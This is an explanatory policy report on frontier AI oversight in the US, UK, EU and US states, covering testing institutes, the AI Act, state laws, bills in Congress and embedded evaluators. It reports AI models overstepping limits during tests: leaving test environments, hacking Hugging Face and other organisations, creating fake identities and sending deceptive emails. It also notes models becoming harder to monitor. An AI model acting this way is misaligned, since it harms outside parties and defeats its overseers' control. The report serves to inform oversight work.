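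### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed a separate voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agrees to have robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check that they work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

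Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it. It covers a company's controls year-round, which a 30-day review of one model can't do. But the auditors send their reports to the board of the company they audit, and six weeks later the administration still hadn't said how it would check compliance.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

An office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing AI systems before release than the NSA, CISA or any other office in Washington. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

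By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that month it added Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, so they are broader than the benchmark in the executive order. Rozen noticed that the Commerce Department removed the details from its website six days after announcing the new agreements.

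The centre does this on a budget that would be negligible to many of the companies it tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts that budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for this year because it includes half of a two-year loan.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, a decision that Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the department expected to name a permanent replacement within weeks, but in November the head of NIST was still also serving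 as director.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter sent on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the two agencies to work together and keep the research as public as possible. He cited the centre's work on DeepSeek, which had exposed security flaws in the Chinese company's models and so helped American businesses avoid them. Few deployers could test a model that thoroughly themselves. A free government assessment would be of some use to an insurer choosing a claims tool, even if it did not cover roof damage.

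Under a change in October, three senior officials at the US AI testing agency would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials were describing the arrangement as informal.

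Critics fear the White House could now soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The events of June support the second view, because they suggest the centre has little influence to lose. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

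The critics also have good reasons to worry, though most of those reasons predate the move. The White House removed a director and the administration halted publication while the centre still reported to Commerce. As long as the centre's results stay secret, nobody outside can tell whether an official has changed one. The hopeful reading will look much stronger if the centre starts publishing again, including results that embarrass a company the president favours.

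### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute came out of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. Its American counterpart has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of the UK institute's, which implies a UK budget of around $80 million. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff. Neither institute has direct regulatory powers.

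The British institute is also close to government. Transformer reported in July that the institute's chief technology officer was advising the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. So close ties to political leaders or intelligence agencies don't by themselves stop an institute from publishing.

The institute has access to more than the public version of a model. In one round of cyber tests in July, it gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and switched off key safety filters. The models were supposed to attack a test environment, but they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They set up fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software, and sent deceptive emails.

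The institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they are far from independent observations and don't show that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times as likely to act this way. Its researchers don't fully understand why the models left the test environment. The episode does show that a government's own test can hurt outsiders when the model is good enough at hacking and has a live connection. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. It also published the findings, which reflected badly on its own precautions as well as on the two models.

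OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The American centre may have reported its findings privately, but outsiders can see at least some of what the British institute found.

### The dispute over early access

Despite its good work, the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration. Anthropic gave no explanation.

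A possible explanation for what Anthropic did in September emerged on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that Washington had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the British institute before release, and had now dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story, with no immediate comment from the administration or either company. Nobody has confirmed that the request was the reason for Anthropic's action.

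Britain had the larger institute and the better published record, but it still did not get to test a major model before its release. It had no law it could use to require testing, and the companies have much more to fear from the US government than from the British one. A voluntary arrangement between an institute and a developer therefore also depends on the developer's home government.

### Voluntary or compulsory

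A voluntary procedure is quick to set up. The White House had a framework in two months, far less time than a law would have taken. Developers may also answer more frankly when testers cannot punish them. But a developer with an alarming result and a competitor close behind has the most reason not to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by a major developer among the order's possible gaps, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review that is too short.

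Compulsory testing, which the EU can already impose and some members of Congress want, closes the first gap. It also helps companies, because a law has to say what a developer must submit and who decides, and it usually gives the developer some way to contest the decision. The current American procedure is voluntary, though past export controls put pressure on developers to comply. Its terms are undefined, and there is no known route of appeal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

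### Secret or published

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Leaked questions could contaminate the training data of later models. Criminals could use a list of the attacks that best separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Developers will also show officials more of an unreleased product if they trust the officials to keep it confidential.

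These arguments apply to test questions, detailed results and trade secrets, but hardly to the definition of "state of the art" or the rules for becoming a trusted partner. A bank that gets a model early can repair its systems before its competitors do, and the banks left out have a fair claim to know why they were excluded.

Secrecy also makes it harder to catch the government's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to notice an error. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. It has several agencies develop the benchmark and the threshold, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold, the verdict on each model, or both. On any reading, the NSA both helps to develop the test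 and judges the results. It may also have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into networks.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, act as independent assessors, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The assessors would take no money from developers, which would address one conflict of interest, but the proposal would do less about the other, because the Defense Department sponsors these centres and includes the NSA. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days. Even so, a second team that can see the classified tests is much better than none, and adding one would not weaken secrecy in any way that matters.

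### Hacking alone or other dangers too

The order's benchmark measures only hacking. The NSA is strong in this area, and hacking is comparatively easy to test because a computer can check within minutes whether an attack worked. Checking whether a model helps someone grow a virus takes longer. But the consequences of a mistake are arguably worse in biology, where no one can issue a patch. A model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at virology could fall below the order's threshold, unless officials read the leaked phrase about national security risks broadly. CAISI would then have to catch the problem.

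### One country's tests or several

A second government's tests are most useful when they differ from the first's. Suppose each of two institutes misses a certain flaw half the time. If their methods are unrelated, both will miss it only a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If they run the same tests in the same way, the second institute adds almost nothing. The weaknesses listed in the developers' system cards are some evidence that the British tests add something.

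However, every extra institute with early access is another place a dangerous model could leak from. The United States and Britain already have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, and they could divide the work, for example with one leading on biology and the other on hacking. Each would then have to trust results it hadn't produced, which is difficult when one side has stopped publishing.

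On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could range from an auditor that the developer hires to a foreign institute with access before release, and after this autumn Britain has an obvious interest in the second. The compact would need the agreement of the United States, which is also in the G20. Business Quarter (2026), in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so for now the institute will keep testing the models that developers choose to show it.

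## What the law requires of developers

Unlike Britain, the EU has a law that imposes duties on developers who offer the most capable models there. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. California has had a narrower law since January, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. Congress is still debating a federal law that might override all three state laws.

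### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose what it calls "systemic risk". The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the wording after this summer's changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

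A common rule of thumb gives a sense of how much that is. Training takes about six operations per token of text for each of the model's weights:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁵. Most outside estimates put GPT-4 above that level in 2023, so the category can now include models far behind the frontier.

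The advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before the model exists, which is too early to test its abilities. But the count is a poor measure of danger, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers can be very capable. The Commission can therefore apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer whose model is above the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can try to show that the model is an exception.

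### What those developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and keep that information up to date. Developers who publish their weights under an open licence are exempt from the documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. If the storm claim had happened in Europe, the vendor would have had updated information when the model changed in November. The insurer might still have received nothing, because developers owe this duty only to companies that build systems, and the insurer had bought one.

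For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including by attacking it, and then assess and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the machines it runs on from intruders.

These duties are broad enough that two competent companies could read them differently. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) fills in the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, but Meta refused when the code came out in July 2025, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

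Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework similar to those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use, and sends the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. The developer must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI no longer has persuasion on its own list, but the code it signed requires it to cover harmful manipulation.

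The chapter also requires qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. For incident reports, it replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. A developer has two days to make a first report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The developer must also state which attackers its defences should stop, including at least outside criminals and its own staff.

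The code still leaves most of the substance to developers, who must define the level of risk they will accept and justify it. The developer therefore makes the first judgement about whether a model like Mythos 5.1 falls short of a threshold, but an official can now reject the company's reasoning.

### What the Commission can do about it

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) says dialogue is still the first choice. If dialogue fails, the office can demand information, demand access to a model for testing, order the developer to reduce a risk, and issue fines. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

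The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

Withdrawal and recall, the Commission's strongest power, are borrowed from product law and are least effective for open models. The Act defines recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could do this in an afternoon, but no developer can do it for weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

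Even so, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", and that developers should get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised recall in connection with particular incidents before.

### The first requests for information

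The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letters requesting information went out on 1 September, to more than 30 companies. But that is the day the Commission told the press it had sent them, according to the AFP report *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had already discussed the letters in an interview the week before.

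According to that interview, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission sent two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, because they had not published the training summary or had ignored informal requests. Only some developers of the most advanced models were asked about security. Virkkunen said she had left out others because her staff had been in close contact with them for months. The Commission has not named any of the recipients.

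In its security questions, the Commission asked developers how they stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and then risks a fine.

These questions are reasonable but somewhat modest, because the answers show only what a company says it does. A developer with good lawyers can answer all of them well. Someone has to look at the systems or test the model to find out whether the answers are true.

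### Do the rules reach a model inside the laboratory?

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. In October, the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

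*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that formal investigations could open in December or January. For now, the Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The legal difficulty, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified in October, is that the Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test.

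The companies have a decent argument that the Act does not cover the two incidents. Both happened during testing, and the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The exclusion exists so that laboratories can experiment without first asking EU regulators for permission.

The Commission could reply in at least two ways. First, the Act makes developers of systemic-risk models assess risks from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale and use, a requirement that would mean little if everything inside the laboratory were exempt. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though the Commission has not said so. Second, the exclusion covers only work done before a model goes on the market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act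 enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, the exclusion may not apply to it.

A third argument, weaker than it looks, is that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the model was operating in the real world when it attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had not set out to run a real-world test, so a court would have to decide whether a company can conduct one by accident.

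The answer matters well beyond these two companies because developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, increasingly for AI research. If the duties begin only when a model goes on sale, the EU has no control over how developers use it during that period, when some of the more worrying things could happen.

### A few dozen people

Stan says the unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. The two figures probably describe the same unit at different times. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain thinks supervising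 general-purpose models needs at least 160 people by 2030, which is about four times either figure.

The office has help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the 60 independent experts on its scientific panel, Alessandro Abate of Oxford as a new scientific adviser, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build on a model can also report its developer, which could be useful because a vendor that runs the model all day may notice a problem long before the 36 people in Brussels do.

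Still, the office has far fewer staff than it needs to use its powers. It has to read documents as long as Anthropic's system cards from every developer above the threshold. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, according to Uuk's summary of the letter. The groups want the EU to be able to check these reports, including how much computing power a company used or how a model scored. Without that ability, inspectors can notice a missing document much more easily than an error in one they have received.

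### California, New York and Illinois

American states began by requiring disclosure. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier safety law in the country. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

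Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a report, which can be an ordinary system card. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. California's law therefore explicitly covers internal use, which EU law may or may not cover, though the state receives only a summary of the risks.

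A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if it comes from one of three causes: a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The storm claim meets neither condition. It would take 125,000 homeowners, each short by $8,000, to reach $1 billion, and a bad summary is not one of the listed causes.

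The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights, the developer has to report it as a theft only if someone dies or is injured. The statute's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that includes property damage, so an employee might be legally protected for speaking up about a theft that the company had no duty to report.

The more basic weakness is that California lets developers choose the promises it enforces. A company can owe up to $1 million for breaking its own framework but nothing for writing a vague one, so a careful lawyer would advise it to promise less. However, the company has to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons, which would make it awkward to change a threshold just as a model approaches it.

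New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended act drops the ban and closely follows the text of California's law. Illinois then used the same template for SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

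Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table's penalties and dates for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the incident deadlines come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

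| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Essentially the same as California | Closely follows California and New York |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; summarise risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Much the same framework and reports, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same framework and reports, with stronger internal channels for whistleblowers |
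| Independent audit | None, but the framework must describe the use of outside assessors | None | Every year, with a redacted report published |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
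| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

These penalties are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year, while EU fines can reach 3%. A state attorney general's lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more through what it made public than through the fine.

The laws could still change or be overturned. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a judge can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and Congress can override one.

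### The bills in Congress

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Most proposals since then would combine an override of state laws with some federal rule, though they differ on how strong that rule should be.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. Mills reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, fines for a single violation would reach California's $1 million maximum in four days and total about $91 million after a year.

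Anthropic had been circulating its own bill before Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Other proposals include a House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act, and a Senate draft based on a duty of care. A duty of care requires companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and courts generally decide afterwards what would have been reasonable.

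The sharpest disagreement is over state law. Anthropic's draft would override some of it, and The Next Web reports that the company told critics the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A clause overriding only state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models would affect three statutes, while one overriding state laws "relating to artificial intelligence" could also remove rules on hiring software or on chatbots for children, which no frontier safety bill would replace.

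Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies against decisions like the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, which followed no public standard. The protection would be incomplete, however, unless Congress also limited the use of export controls. But the government would find it very hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent when even the developer is unsure whether its model has reached a threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can act first and defend its decision in court later.

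The bills also differ on whether evaluators need a government licence. Anthropic's draft would not require one. A licence would stop developers from seeking out a lenient tester and give banks and insurers some reason to trust the results. But few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a slow licensing office could shut out new ones. An administration could also revoke an evaluator's licence because it disliked the findings, a real concern after what happened at the Commerce Department's testing centre this year.

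None of these bills is likely to pass soon. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress, partly over voters' worries about AI and data centres, as Uuk notes. President Trump can still veto any bills they pass.

### One federal rule or many state ones

Developers release the same frontier model in every state, so when California regulates it, they will normally change what they do everywhere. Californian legislators therefore make rules for people who can't vote for them. That alone doesn't make such a law invalid. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. The federal government also has information that the states lack. It runs the classified tests, and California's emergency services office has no way to check a developer's summary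 against them. A company can manage three sets of paperwork but perhaps not fifty, particularly if its revenue is just above the threshold.

The state laws are fairly consistent so far, although Levi and colleagues already describe them as a patchwork. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger, would meet all three deadlines. If the federal government adopts an incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, California can let developers comply with that rule instead.

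The main argument for state regulation is that states have acted. If the 2025 ban had become law, California could not enforce SB 53, and Illinois probably would not have required audits. From 2028, Illinois will provide some evidence on whether annual audits find problems, and Congress can decide whether to adopt them. A mistake in a single federal rule would be harder to notice, because no state would have a different rule to compare it with.

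A single federal standard seems better if it is at least as demanding as the state laws it replaces, and worse if it mostly removes them. A compromise would set a federal minimum for frontier safety and let states add to it, but developers would still face several sets of rules, which they want Congress to prevent.

### Disclosure or approval

None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. A developer in the EU must notify the regulator, test the model and document it, but can then release it without waiting for the regulator's response.

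Disclosure requirements suit a field that has no agreed tests. They make companies write down what they do, so outsiders can compare companies and employees can cite the document when practice differs from it. They cost little, and the regulator doesn't need to know more than the developer. California's legislature made a similar argument when it passed SB 53, and added that voluntary reports had been too inconsistent to rely on.

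Publication alone doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A developer could report, accurately and on time, that its model might help someone build a biological weapon, and release it that afternoon. People who favour approval point out that makers of drugs and airliners have to show that their products are safe before selling them. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information. It also protects a cautious company from a reckless competitor, since neither can launch without permission.

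A drug regulator has trials with agreed endpoints, and a pill doesn't change after approval, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months and decisions about the higher thresholds depend on judgement. An official with 30 days to review a model and a saturated test would also have to rely on judgement, and would know less about the model than its developer. If officials were nervous, they would delay useful products. If they were overworked, they would approve nearly everything, which might be worse than having no approval process because customers would trust the approval. Approval before release would also miss what a model does inside the company before then.

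For most updates to a model that runs on the developer's servers, disclosure backed by a power to intervene seems better than requiring approval, provided that the regulator has enough staff to use the power. The developer can switch such a model off if something goes wrong. Requiring approval makes much more sense for publishing the weights of a model at or near the highest thresholds, because no later order can recall them.

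## Independent evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

Regulators mostly see what developers send them, so someone has to check from inside a company whether it does what it has promised. Since March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few outsiders do this. In these embedded assessments, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

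### What a test from outside misses

Evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers may learn a lot about the model but almost nothing about how the company uses it. Suppose a developer lets agents write code all weekend while a monitoring program checks their work and flags anything unusual. An outside evaluator can test whether the model tends to misbehave, but she can't check whether the monitoring program covered the right project or whether anyone had opened its alerts by Monday.

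Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues against testing only the finished model, since some of the worst risks arise during internal use and many depend on the company's own controls. The argument seems right, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself.

A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for evaluators to test remotely, but the evaluators would have to trust that the copy matched the original, which changes all the time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that working on site can be safer for the developer, because remote evaluators often need passwords or keys that a thief could steal. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March 2026, and that in May attackers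 probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Having evaluators use a company laptop in a locked room removes much of that risk. However, evaluators on site overhear things that they would not hear if they worked remotely.

### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before they start.

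The first is what to examine. For risks from a company's own use of AI, they recommend at least three areas. Monitoring of internal agents is the easiest place to start, because METR has already shown that an outsider can test it, though the results go out of date quickly. Limits on agents' access to resources such as files, websites and computing power matter most when monitoring fails. Companies may be reluctant to show outsiders these limits, since the details would also help an attacker. Alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, is the hardest to assess. Evaluators who can test versions saved during training may catch behaviour that has disappeared from the finished model, but this requires a senior researcher's expertise and access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

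Evaluators can gather information from systems, people and documents. Testing a live system shows how it behaves, although a realistic attack can set off false alarms or interrupt real work. Staff know things that nobody has written down, but they may choose their words carefully around an evaluator or move a conversation to a channel she can't see. Documents let her compare the company's claims with its records, but they carry a legal risk because a court can demand them. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to use all three sources, so that each can expose gaps in the others.

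Evaluators could stay for a fixed period, which is the easiest to plan but can end just as they find something. They could instead stay until they have answered an agreed set of questions, but this makes costs unpredictable and invites arguments about whether an answer is good enough. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence, because evaluators then see changes as they happen and can check whether a fix lasted. However, this takes up the time of scarce evaluators, and those who spend years alongside the staff may start to think like them.

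If evaluators don't stay permanently, someone has to decide when they visit. Letting the developer decide makes it easy to start, but the developer may invite them mainly when it expects good news. A regular schedule removes that choice and lets readers compare results over time, though it also gives staff time to tidy up before each visit. Visits after events such as a serious incident or a large jump in capability bring evaluators in when they are most useful, provided the developer tells them about the event. Surprise visits, which food and nuclear inspectors use, are best for seeing how the company normally works, but they are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

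The contract has to cover access, security, independence and legal protection. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and should get more on request unless the developer gives a reason for refusing. Evaluators would accept logging of their activity and limits on what they take home. The company also needs to promise not to sue them for tests it agreed to, because the risk of a lawsuit may make them too cautious. Security rules can be too strict, for example if they give the company control of the evaluators' notes.

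The parties must also decide what to publish. Publishing nothing protects secrets best and makes companies most willing to take part, but it tells the public nothing. A bare statement that a review took place could do harm if customers mistook it for a pass. A summary is quicker to clear for publication than a detailed report, but only the detailed report lets other experts check the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from these reports but not embarrassing findings. Another option is an exit clause that lets the developer block a report as long as the public learns that the review happened. This might persuade hesitant companies to take part, and a missing report would be a warning, though nobody outside would know how serious the problem was.

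Without a formal procedure for reporting serious problems, evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. A named senior employee can be held to account, but may have reasons to play down a damaging finding. The board has more authority, if it is independent enough to use it. A government body can act even when the whole company refuses, but companies may not volunteer for an assessment that could lead to a government report. Charnock and colleagues propose going first to the senior employee, then to the board, and to the government only in exceptional cases. Without the government option, an evaluator whose warning the board ignores can only publish what the contract allows or become a whistleblower.

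### The first arrangements

METR ran the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, carried out a review inside OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. According to Charnock and colleagues, they gave much of this work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. Together, the two reviews found gaps in how the companies monitored their internal agents.

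METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and drew on some fifteen interviews and internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they were before October 2025, whatever the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A simple calculation, taking 80% of the extra 0.9, would put the effect of AI alone at a factor of about 1.7. A calculation that included models from all developers put the overall figure at only 1.4.

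Outsiders rarely learn such things about a company's internal use of AI, and even California receives only a summary of the risks. METR could also disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

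Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry, perhaps even on safety grounds. But readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models, but it is much less than being able to examine the evidence.

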